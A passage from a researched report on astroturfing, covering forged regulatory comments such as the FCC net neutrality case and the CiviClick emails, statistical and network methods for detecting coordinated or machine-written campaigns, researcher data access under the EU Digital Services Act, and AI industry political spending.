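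Media Bridge denied any fraud. It argued that a high match rate was a sign of validity, because most Americans' details have leaked at some point. This is a reasonable objection to the 94 per cent figure alone, but it does not explain why no other major uploader's list overlapped with that breach by more than half. Reporters also found oddities from the breach in the comments, including a street address with underscores in place of spaces and a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia. Of about 100,000 names on comments opposing a rule on television set-top boxes in 2016, 99.9 per cent appeared again a year later on comments opposing net neutrality. Few real campaigns could reach that proportion of their old supporters, let alone persuade them all to comment on a different issue.

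How analysts filter the comments can decide which side seems to have won. Kao removed all duplicates and identified campaigns, which left fewer than 800,000 comments, and read a random sample of 1,000. Only three clearly favoured repeal. Next TV's *BFA Study* reports that a study commissioned by Broadband for America found 69.9 per cent support for repeal after excluding fake and unverifiable comments. That study discounted comments with made-up email domains or foreign addresses, most of which supported net neutrality. Such filters catch crude fakes but let through comments that use real Americans' names and addresses, which is what the industry's contractors had supplied. Kao's filter had the opposite bias, because it excluded everyone who had sincerely signed a form letter.

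Bagdoyan put the overall tally at about 13 million comments for net neutrality and 9 million against. Subtracting the attorney general's count of fakes on each side leaves roughly 3.7 million for and half a million against. The second figure is very uncertain because it is a small difference between two large rounded numbers. Even so, most real commenters probably supported net neutrality, contrary to the industry's result, but by a majority well short of Kao's 99.7 per cent.

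### Asking the commenters

As with the coal letters, the most direct test is to ask the supposed senders whether they wrote. In 2018 Gary Simrill, the majority leader of the South Carolina House, received a form email about an energy merger in a good friend's name. He called the friend, who had not sent it. BuzzFeed News's source said LCX and Media Bridge had worked on that campaign too.

With thousands of comments, an investigator has to contact a random sample. Suppose that 200 people reply and 40 of them deny writing. The estimated share of fakes is 40/200, or 20 per cent. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

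1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) = 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 14.5 and 25.5 per cent. This holds only if the 200 who replied are typical of everyone who supposedly commented.

People who reply to an investigator may well not be representative of everyone named on the comments. Suppose an investigator wrote to 800 people and 200 replied, with 160 confirming that they had sent the comment and 40 denying it. Fakes would make up 20 per cent of the comments with replies. Across all 800, the share would be 5 per cent if everyone who didn't reply was a genuine commenter, and 80 per cent if none were. The estimate also depends on who is more likely to reply. If 40 per cent of genuine commenters replied but only 10 per cent of people whose names had been used without permission, the 160 confirmations would represent 400 genuine comments and the 40 denials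 400 fake ones, so half the comments would be fake. If the victims were angry and replied more readily than genuine commenters, 20 per cent would be too high. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this bias. Following up by telephone or post can help, as can reporting undeliverable addresses separately.

Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes two surveys of supposed commenters on net neutrality. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 2,757 of them, 72 per cent said they had not posted the comment. Startup Policy Lab, a San Francisco group, sampled 450,000, and 88 per cent of respondents linked to pro-repeal comments denied writing them, against 4 per cent for pro-neutrality comments. Techdirt concluded that nearly all the support for the existing rules was real.

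The attorney general later found about 9.3 million fake comments on the pro-neutrality side, roughly 70 per cent of that side's total. The survey had missed them because many used invented email addresses, so its messages bounced and no one could reply to deny having commented. Its result was close to correct for the other side, where the contractors had used real people's addresses. Kao, who led the survey's data work, had warned on HackerNoon of a huge discrepancy in response rates and had published the results as preliminary.

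GAO's own survey is more careful but has a similar limitation. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) drew random samples of comments to ten agencies from 2013 to 2017 and estimated that between 5 and 30 per cent of supposed commenters, depending on the agency, had not written, with a margin of error of up to 9 points. For the net neutrality comments, 63 per cent of respondents confirmed that they had written, 24 per cent denied it and 13 per cent could not remember, which Bagdoyan attributed to the time that had passed. The survey covered only comments with email addresses, and most comments at eight of the ten agencies had none. The results suggest that false attribution is not limited to one notorious case, though honest people who have forgotten clicking a form will sometimes deny having commented.

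### The CiviClick emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing it, which a spokesperson told Canary Media was an unusually high number.

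The Los Angeles Times later used public records, which agency staff corroborated, to trace the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Canary Media reported that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company.

These facts show which platform produced the comments and how many there were, but not that 20,000 people were impersonated. A resident who opposes the rule and lets software draft the email has done much the same as someone who signs a trade association's form letter. If a resident agreed to a general statement about energy costs and the software added specific claims they never saw, the campaign has misstated what a real person agreed to. If the resident was never asked, the campaign has invented a participant, regardless of how well the comment is written.

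The allegation of impersonation covers only some of the comments in the headline number. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced a letter asking for an inquiry, which also went to four district attorneys. State senator Ben Allen said that if automated systems had generated false or misleading comments in constituents' names, somebody had to investigate. In a second statement, Sierra Club (2026) said that some of the comments used people's names without their knowledge or consent. The club is an environmental group campaigning on the issue, and "some" could mean a few comments or thousands.

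A fairly small sample could settle this. If 400 randomly chosen senders out of the 20,000 replied, the margin of error would be at most 5 percentage points, though the same caution about those who don't reply would apply. CiviClick's records of who agreed to what, and when, would also help. It is harder to show that the emails swayed the board, as Planning Magazine says they did. One changed vote would have produced a tie, but board members may have had other reasons to hesitate over a rule that affected so many households.

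Language models weaken one of the older tests for fake comments, which is to look for a shared template. Kao could find the 1.3 million mail-merged comments this way, but a model can write each letter from scratch, with a different argument and tone. Investigators will have to rely more on upload records and on asking people whether they sent the comments.

Rules that affect the AI industry also attract mass comment campaigns, which can be open about what they are. Food & Water Watch's *Don't Roll Back Public Comments* asks supporters to oppose an Environmental Protection Agency proposal that would end the federal requirement for public participation in permits for smaller sources of air pollution. The group says the change would cover AI data centres. Its name is on the page, and supporters can read the letter before they enter their own names and addresses. Removing duplicates would reduce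 the campaign to a single text even if every sender were sincere.

### What checks would cost

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in a 2021 recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) says the recommendation covers tools such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software, and programs that remove duplicates. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should welcome identical comments as one comment with many signatures.

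That last idea suits a system in which officials weigh arguments, since they would read the argument once and still know how many people had signed. It would not authenticate the signatures. A reCAPTCHA test on the FCC's web form would not have stopped Media Bridge, which uploaded its comments in bulk.

Email confirmation, which counts a comment only after the sender clicks a link, would have worked better. The link would have gone to the owners of the copied addresses, most of whom would presumably have ignored it or complained. The FCC had a validation step in 2017, but Pew could confirm that only 3 per cent of comments went through it. Confirmation is weaker against disposable addresses, which can also receive links. More than 8 million comments used such addresses. Agencies can block known providers, but some keep changing their domain names.

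Requiring an email address would also exclude people who have none or would rather not give one. Formal identity checks would exclude all anonymous commenters, including employees who want to report a problem in their own industry. Agencies told GAO they suspected that probing identities would discourage people from commenting. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The benefit of checking identities is also limited, because the law requires agencies to judge a comment by its substance.

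In a statement, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Free Press objected that a draft of the Conference's proposals might still treat genuine mass comments as a disruption, and argued that open participation matters most to communities of colour. An essay published by the Center for Progressive Reform contends that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. The coalition's objection is fair where an agency treats duplicates as spam, but giving more weight to the number of comments would also give people more reason to fake them.

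Since 2021 agencies have mostly chosen to warn readers about the data's limits, and they have carried out all ten of GAO's recommendations to do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, now states that it does not independently verify commenters' identities. The warnings require nothing of commenters, but they also don't prevent forgery.

Checks aimed at bulk uploaders look like a better option. An agency could require anyone who files thousands of comments at once to name their client and keep proof of each person's consent, and could then contact a random sample from every batch. It could also send a notice to any email address on a comment, with no reply required, so that people would learn if someone had used their name. Individuals could still comment on their own as they do now, including anonymously or without an email address.

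## Coordination and what it can prove

An official can check a suspicious letter by telephoning its supposed signer, but social media accounts seldom carry a real name or telephone number. Researchers who suspect a staged campaign therefore usually have only the accounts' public behaviour to examine. Some look for signs of automation in each account separately, while others compare accounts to look for coordination. Comparing accounts has the better record, but it shows only that they acted together, which honest people also often do.

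### The trouble with bot scores

For most of the 2010s, research on online manipulation focused on social bots, which are accounts run by software. Researchers usually trained a machine-learning model on accounts already labelled as human or automated, then used it to score each new account based on that account's own features.

Keller and colleagues call the use of bot detection to study astroturfing "a fundamental conceptual mismatch". Bot detection can flag an automated account that posts hourly weather readings and deceives nobody, yet miss a person paid to post under a false name. Bot scores also give researchers no independent way to check whether a flagged account belongs to the campaign they are studying. Schoch and colleagues add that automated accounts make up only a small part of recent astroturfing campaigns, and that the validity of bot scores is disputed.

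Some staged behaviour looks odd only when several accounts are examined together. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give the example of usernames. Anyone may change a username, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a group of accounts that pass the same names around. In March 2017 they saw 23 Twitter accounts take the same name within five days, two years after its original owner had made the news with an offensive tweet about President Obama. Another six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be collecting political donations from both sides.

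### How network detection works

Pacheco and colleagues set out a general procedure that most later studies follow. The researcher first chooses a *trace*, the kind of behaviour to compare across accounts, such as the links they share, the posts they repost, or their wording, images, names or posting times. Choosing a trace means guessing how the campaign operates. A researcher who suspects a campaign is promoting a website would compare links, and would miss one that worked entirely through reposts.

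The researcher then links each account to every item it used and records how often it used each one. The researcher also removes accounts with little activity, because two people who have each posted a single picture could easily match by accident. In a study of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues excluded accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images.

Rare items need more weight than popular ones, because thousands of strangers will share the day's biggest news story but few will share the same three obscure blog posts. A common way to weight items is to multiply the number of times an account used an item by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item.

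Each account is now a list of weighted numbers, and the researcher can measure how alike two lists are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of item i for the two accounts. The result is 1 if the accounts used the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they had no items in common.

Suppose that a dataset holds 1,000 accounts. Five hundred of them shared a popular news story, which therefore has a weight of log₁₀(1,000/500), or about 0.3. Ten accounts shared blog post X, ten shared Y and ten shared Z, so each blog post has a weight of log₁₀(1,000/10), or 2. Three of the accounts shared these items as follows:

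| Account | News story | Post X | Post Y | Post Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After weighting, A becomes (0.3, 2, 2, 0), B becomes (0.3, 4, 2, 0) and C becomes (0.3, 0, 0, 2). The similarity of A and B is

(0.3 × 0.3 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 2) ÷ (√8.09 × √20.09) = 12.09 ÷ 12.75 = 0.95.

The score for A and C is 0.09 ÷ (√8.09 × √4.09), or 0.02, and the score for B and C is 0.01. Without the weights, A and C would have scored 0.41 only because they had read the same news.

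Next, the researcher keeps only the strongest links and looks for clusters among the accounts they connect. For example, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, compared 49,333 accounts, which form about 1.2 billion possible pairs, and kept only the strongest 0.001% of links for each trace. After ignoring clusters of fewer than six accounts, they were left with 11 groups containing 541 accounts in total.

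Finally, somebody has to read the posts, since the calculation cannot distinguish a malicious group from a harmless one. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious cluster by hand.

The threshold for how similar two accounts must be is a matter of judgement, and it affects what the result means. A rule that keeps the most similar pairs will always keep some, even in a dataset where no accounts coordinated. A stricter approach estimates how often independent accounts would coincide and keeps only the pairs that coincide more often than that. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano et al., 2026), a study of Japanese-language reposting on X, took this approach. It counted two accounts as synchronised only if they reposted the same things within a minute of each other significantly more often than their separate habits would produce.

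Timing helps for the same reason. Several people may well share the same link, but they are unlikely to do it repeatedly within a short time unless something connects them. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) compares several methods based on this reasoning. One of them, used to investigate propaganda against the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue volunteers, linked accounts that retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

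### Testing the method against court records

Researchers can rarely check their clusters against a list of the accounts involved, because the people who run staged campaigns do not publish one. A South Korean criminal case provided such a list. In December 2012, days before a presidential election, an opposition legislator found a National Intelligence Service agent in an office that the agency was using for a covert online campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors recovered account names and passwords from emails, and the court proceedings listed 1,008 account names.

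Keller and colleagues found 702 of these accounts in a 10 per cent sample of Twitter posts from the second half of 2012. The accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and fell quiet at weekends, when ordinary users were most active. Their activity also dropped abruptly on the day the agent was discovered, although the election was only a week away.

The clearest sign was repetition. The accounts had posted about 100,000 original tweets, and about 45,000 of these had the same text as tweets from several of the agency's accounts. In more than half of these cases, the copies appeared in the same second. Keller and colleagues call this *co-tweeting*, defined as two accounts posting the same message within a minute of each other. *Co-retweeting* means two accounts retweet the same message within a minute.

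Court documents help explain why professional spies were so careless. Agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained, but their supervisors seem to have offered no reward for making the accounts believable. An agent with dozens of accounts could meet the target by pasting one message into all of them. Keller and colleagues expect the same in other campaigns, because a sponsor can easily count posts, but judging whether they are convincing would take much longer.

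They then searched the wider data for accounts that behaved like the known ones and found 834 more suspects (the article's introduction gives 921). The agency had shut down its accounts after the exposure, so they checked whether the suspects had also gone silent. About 40 per cent of a random sample of users were still active, compared with 0.5 per cent of the known agency accounts and between 1 and 8 per cent of the suspects, depending on the trace. This is strong evidence that most of the suspects were agency accounts, though a few probably belonged to enthusiastic conservatives. Even with the suspects' activity included, the campaign seems to have had little influence on political discussion on Twitter.

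Schoch and colleagues then looked for the same habits in a wider set of 46 campaigns, concentrating on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. All but the Korean campaign came from archives that Twitter had released. They flagged an account if it had co-tweeted with another account even once, or co-retweeted with one at least ten times. On average, this caught 74 per cent of the accounts in a campaign. For the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, it caught more than 80 per cent and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary users.

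The low false-alarm rate is more impressive than it would be against random users, because the researchers chose comparison users who resembled the campaign accounts. Some were in the same country and tweeted about as often, and others were also using the same hashtags at the same time. Plain retweeting gave the most false alarms of the three behaviours they tried, since people can independently decide to share the same interesting tweet.

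One weakness is that Twitter selected the campaigns. If its staff found them by looking for synchronised posts, a method that does the same would naturally do well. The Korean list does not have this problem, because it came from the agents' own computers. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019), a newspaper article about an earlier stage of the research, also reported signs that Twitter had not looked for co-tweeting as the researchers defined it. But the archives contain only campaigns that somebody caught, so the 74 per cent may be too high for campaigns run by more careful people.

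### Videos and habits

All of these tests used Twitter, where copies are easy to recognise. On TikTok, two people can post clearly the same video without any file, caption or sound matching exactly. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (*Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, 2025) therefore compared music, speech, images, descriptions and hashtags separately across 24,463 videos posted with German party hashtags in the two weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election.

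Each trace turned up different groups of accounts, including some with similar usernames that were active only around the election. Each was also prone to a different kind of error. TikTok encourages users to borrow popular sounds, so a shared soundtrack can link videos about different subjects. Users also copy a video to disagree with it, sometimes adding their own reaction alongside it, and a program may count this as support.

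Combining traces may reduce such errors, but it can also miss coordinated accounts. According to *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025), a rule that requires accounts to match on every trace catches only the most tightly coordinated users, while one that accepts a match on any single trace lets in more coincidences. In the war study, Elmas and colleagues compared five traces and found that no pair of accounts in their clusters matched on more than one, so requiring two matches would have eliminated all 11 groups.

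Other research again judges accounts one at a time, but by what they do instead of what they write. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran false American personas. They estimated how likely each user was, in a given situation, to start a thread, comment on one, reply to somebody or take some other action. They trained one classifier on these habits and another on the text of the users' posts.

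The classifier based on habits had a macro-F1 score of 94.9 per cent, and the one based on text scored 91.2 per cent. Macro-F1 averages the results for staged and ordinary accounts and penalises both missed accounts and false alarms. Given only a user's first three actions, the habit classifier scored 91.4 per cent and the text classifier 74.2 per cent. The Russian accounts tended to begin by starting several threads, whereas newcomers usually reply to other people's. Half of the Russian accounts went on to do little except start threads, but 18 of the 99 behaved much more like ordinary users.

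The results are promising because habits don't depend on wording, which language models can now vary endlessly. But all 99 accounts worked for one organisation between 2015 and 2018, so a classifier trained on their habits may not recognise those of another organisation's accounts. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers rarely have confirmed lists of accounts to train a new one.

### When a machine writes the posts

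Some staged accounts already use language models. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented at least 686 accounts on X that had replied to real users more than 130,000 times. Many of the replies were about sport, probably as camouflage, while the political ones generally backed Republican candidates and conservative positions in that year's American elections. The replies were relevant to the posts they answered. Software was evidently writing them, because the operators had carelessly let some posts include parts of the model's instructions. One account told a senator that it was an AI language model and offered further assistance.

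Network detection has relied largely on spotting copied messages, but a language model can word the same message differently each time. It is difficult to measure how much this weakens detection, because nobody knows which real accounts use a model. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore created their own campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly about conflict in the Middle East and wider geopolitics. They then added fictional channels with posts written by a language model, so they knew exactly which channels were staged. They never published the generated posts.

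A detector that looks for identical text found every copied campaign but did no better than chance when the model wrote new text for each post. A detector that compares meaning did much better, picking out campaigns that posted frequently, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The method performed worse when it had less campaign material to work with. In the hardest test, a randomly chosen campaign channel still had an 87 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen real one. But there were far more real channels than campaign channels, and some of the real ones closely resembled one another. On average, only 3 per cent of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign, so an analyst who started at the top of the list would have spent nearly all their time investigating innocent people.

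Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a complete simulation in which a language model played 100 of the Telegram channels. It tracked the rise and fall of attention to the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel fairly well, but every detector failed inside it. The model's ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the whole population looked like a campaign. A detector's score in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in the real world, even though researchers' control over simulations makes them attractive for testing. The result also suggests that detection will get harder as more ordinary people write with the same few models.

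Detectors of machine-written text examine the prose itself, but they may not solve this problem. In the Telegram study, a classifier trained to separate the model's posts from real posts by the same channels scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separating real posts from other real posts written a few months earlier gave a score of 0.66, so changes in the news accounted for some of the success. The classifier had also been trained on examples from the same model whose posts it was tested on. Its score does not indicate how often it would wrongly flag a real person whose style, language or software was absent from its training data. Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider general-purpose detectors only partly reliable on short social media posts in several languages.

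Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only whether software drafted a message. The important question, as with the CiviClick emails, is whether a real person agreed to it.

### How often real people would be accused

Detector scores can mislead because real users far outnumber staged ones. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts discussing an AI bill, 1,000 of them (1 per cent) staged. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the staged accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag 900 staged accounts and 1,980 real ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be real.

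- Staged accounts flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- Real accounts flagged: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980

*Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are staged. Here it is 900 ÷ (900 + 1,980), or about 31 per cent. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are genuine, even though most people would call the detector accurate.

The answer depends heavily on how common staged accounts are in the first place. For the same detector and the same 100,000 accounts:

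| Accounts that are staged | Staged accounts flagged | Real accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

The share of accounts that are staged affects a detection rule's precision, and therefore how to read published results. Schoch and colleagues compared the Russian campaign with an equal number of ordinary users, so half of the accounts in their test were staged. In such a test, if a rule detected 80 per cent of staged accounts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary ones, about 99 per cent of the accounts it flagged would belong to the campaign. If only 1 per cent of accounts were staged, that figure would fall to about 45 per cent.

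The share of staged accounts varies widely between test datasets. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used 26 collections of known campaigns and ordinary users. One had 20 staged accounts among more than 25,000, and another had 224 staged accounts and 242 ordinary ones. Neither proportion is an estimate for a real debate, where the true share is usually unknown. To judge a published count of "fake accounts", readers need a figure for false alarms and a plausible range for the share of staged accounts.

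A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applying an equally good and fully independent test to the 2,880 flagged accounts would leave 810 staged accounts and about 40 real ones, raising precision to 95 per cent. In practice the mistakes tend to overlap, because wording and timing tests will both flag a committed campaigner who posts the group's text at the group's chosen hour.

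### Why activists look coordinated

Residents who oppose a data centre might all post a link to the same planning notice on the evening before a hearing. The network method gives most weight to this pattern, in which accounts share a rare item within a short time. Schoch and colleagues' detector did not flag the German vaccination campaign they used for comparison, because its supporters wrote their own messages. Campaigns that give supporters a text to copy are much more likely to be flagged.

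In the war study, for example, one of the 11 clusters consisted of accounts that had all posted the same sentence urging lawmakers to press for restraint, with a link to a petition for a ceasefire. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, the Quakers' lobbying organisation, had launched the petition under its own name and promoted it on its website. Judging by the shared text alone, these were supporters using a template from a sponsor that acted openly.

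Elmas and colleagues also noticed that the accounts had written almost nothing else and retweeted heavily. They suggested that someone might have used a bot network, though confirming this would take further work. The cluster is consistent with both a bot network and an openly sponsored campaign, since such a campaign can attract fake participants with or without the sponsor's knowledge. Asking the account holders would do more to settle the question than further calculation.

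Detectors wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. In the hardest of their Telegram tests, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning-based detector to catch 80 per cent of the campaign's channels. It wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the channels sympathetic to Iran, 16 per cent of pro-Russian channels, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording, tested during the war, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent). With so few channels, the percentages are rough. The pattern has an innocent explanation, since outlets that rely on the same few news sources resemble one another whatever their politics. But someone who wanted to discredit one side could choose the detector that flags that side more often.

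Persuasion can produce false alarms too. In the simulation, some of the ordinary channels that followed a campaign channel began to repeat its claims in their own words. Detectors then flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. If a staged campaign about AI persuades people, a researcher who studies only the similarity of posts may mistake them for participants in the campaign.

Toya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 4.43 billion reposts. They studied people who repost something, undo it and repost it again, which puts the same post back in front of their followers. Almost 900,000 posts had at least one person who reposted them three or more times, and nearly three-quarters of those posts had only one such person. When several habitual reposters shared the same post, most of the activity promoted what appeared to be commercial spam. The researchers warn that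 behaviour alone cannot distinguish between spam, promotion, political manipulation and an enthusiastic individual, and they had to read the posts to tell them apart.

### From a cluster to a payer

Proving that a cluster of accounts is fake does not reveal who sponsors it. Linvill and Warren showed that 686 accounts formed a single network, named the language models it used and reconstructed some of its instructions, but they did not know who ran it. They thought a lone hobbyist was highly unlikely, given the number of accounts and the care taken over their design. The network's focus on Republican primaries and a North Carolina voting law did not suggest a foreign government. They thought a domestic campaign was possible, perhaps likely. This is a reasonable guess, but it would not justify naming anyone.

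Who benefits from a campaign is equally weak evidence of who runs it. The largest cluster in the war study mainly amplified two accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Elmas and colleagues say that confirming state sponsorship would require more evidence, because sincere admirers would amplify the same accounts. An opponent could also promote someone clumsily to embarrass them.

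Technical records sometimes lead further, but often only to a supplier. Every tweet used to show the name of the app that posted it. Pote and colleagues examined these names in 43 campaigns that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They found 48 apps named "erased" followed by a number, in campaigns linked to countries including Saudi Arabia, Cuba and Serbia. Those campaigns had no common cause, so the most likely explanation is that their operators rented the same posting service. An investigator who traced a campaign to such a service would have found a contractor with many clients, but not the client behind the campaign, just as the reporters in New Orleans first found the actors and not the electricity company.

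An account's owner may not know what the account is doing. Pote and colleagues found a family of online games that asked players for access to their Twitter accounts. When they tried one with a test account, the app followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without notifying them. A coordinated network can therefore include accounts of real people who never agreed to take part.

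In the South Korean case, investigators identified those responsible through seized computers and testimony. The Twitter data then showed how the campaign had worked and how far it might have extended. Detection is most useful for supporting other evidence in this way, or earlier in an inquiry, when it can show investigators which accounts to ask about.

### Who can examine the data

Outsiders can repeat these tests only if platforms let them see the posts. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Pote and colleagues report that X has since removed the app names that exposed the rented posting service, and they describe its remaining access as extremely expensive. The company also no longer provides the archive of campaigns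 that Schoch and colleagues used. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

The European Union has tried to reopen data access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of these services at about 25. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026.

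Researchers who need only public data, such as visible posts, apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. They may request only what they need to study "systemic risks", a legal category that includes threats to elections and fundamental rights.

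Article 40(4) allows access to non-public data through a longer procedure. As *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains, a researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks the request before sending it to the platform. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles requests about companies based in Ireland, including TikTok. Its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, platforms should publish catalogues of the data they hold. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may request unlisted data.

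DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the system opened. The team waited until 19 February 2026 for an answer and failed five of seven requirements, including proof of its researchers' status and of their independence from commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

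In May 2026, the European Commission and national coordinators met the platforms to help get the first data access requests under way (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access, but that the process was improving.

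Private data could fill some of the gaps that network detection leaves. Schoch and colleagues note that Twitter, unlike outsiders, could see the internet addresses from which accounts connected. Such records could show that 50 apparent strangers were posting from one office, and would clear many activists who had only shared a template. They would not identify who was funding the office. The law also covers risks to the European Union specifically, so a researcher investigating a campaign about an American AI bill would first have to show why it mattered in Europe.

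## Industry money in the AI debate

The American AI industry's largest political operation is Leading the Future, the super PAC behind Build American AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC launched in August 2025 with $100 million and backers including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians who might hold the industry back. By June 2026, Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million, and the venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

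The super PAC is run by Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, who used to work for leading Democrats. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was a vice-president at Targeted Victory. Several of the disputed links depend on these working relationships.

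Much of the industry's money went into elections, where outsiders can trace it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to show that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Public First favours tighter regulation, and its donors include the chief executive of Anthropic. The two networks spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and lost in June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving at more than $180 million, counting donors on both sides.

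Both networks then pulled back, putting only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the PACs had noticed how much the public had come to dislike AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $34 million and had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

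Spending by named donors is not astroturfing. But the industry's best-known supporters are billionaires, which gives it an obvious reason to seek support from ordinary people, and critics say it has hidden, invented or exaggerated that support. The evidence for these charges varies a good deal. A link between a campaign and a sponsor is *documented* if a record, an admission or a first-hand account establishes it. It is *inferred* if the evidence fits that sponsor but could also fit someone else, and *disputed* if the accused deny it and the evidence leaves room for their denial.

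Many of the charges come from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which is a critic of the industry. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls the Midas Project an AI safety nonprofit. Tyler Johnston, the project's executive director, writes many of the reports and is also a party to the dispute, having accused the same political operation of running an anonymous account that attacked Johnston personally. Johnston's longest report on the operation does not say who funds the Midas Project. A reader asked for that information in the comments, which was a fair request to make of a site that investigates other people's donors. However, most of the site's evidence is public posts, links and web code, which readers can check without trusting Johnston.

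### The price of half a million names

Build American AI's 500,000 "grassroots advocates" cost it little more than a dollar each. Dividing the estimated advertising bill by the number of names gives

$500,000 ÷ 500,000 = $1.00 and $600,000 ÷ 500,000 = $1.20.

The calculation assumes that the advertisements brought in every name. Transformer inferred from Google and Meta's records that the advertisements were the main source, so the true cost of each name they brought in may be somewhat higher. Leading the Future's leaders later put the list at close to a million names, but no one can calculate what the additional names cost without an up-to-date advertising figure. For comparison, the broadband industry's 2017 campaign paid about 50 cents for each forged comment submitted to the Federal Communications Commission.

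At that price, a sign-up shows that somebody saw an advertisement and liked it enough to enter their contact details. The ads had 10 to 12 million views, so if they produced the whole list, between 4 and 5 per cent of views led to a sign-up. The people on the list are therefore a small, self-selected part of the audience.

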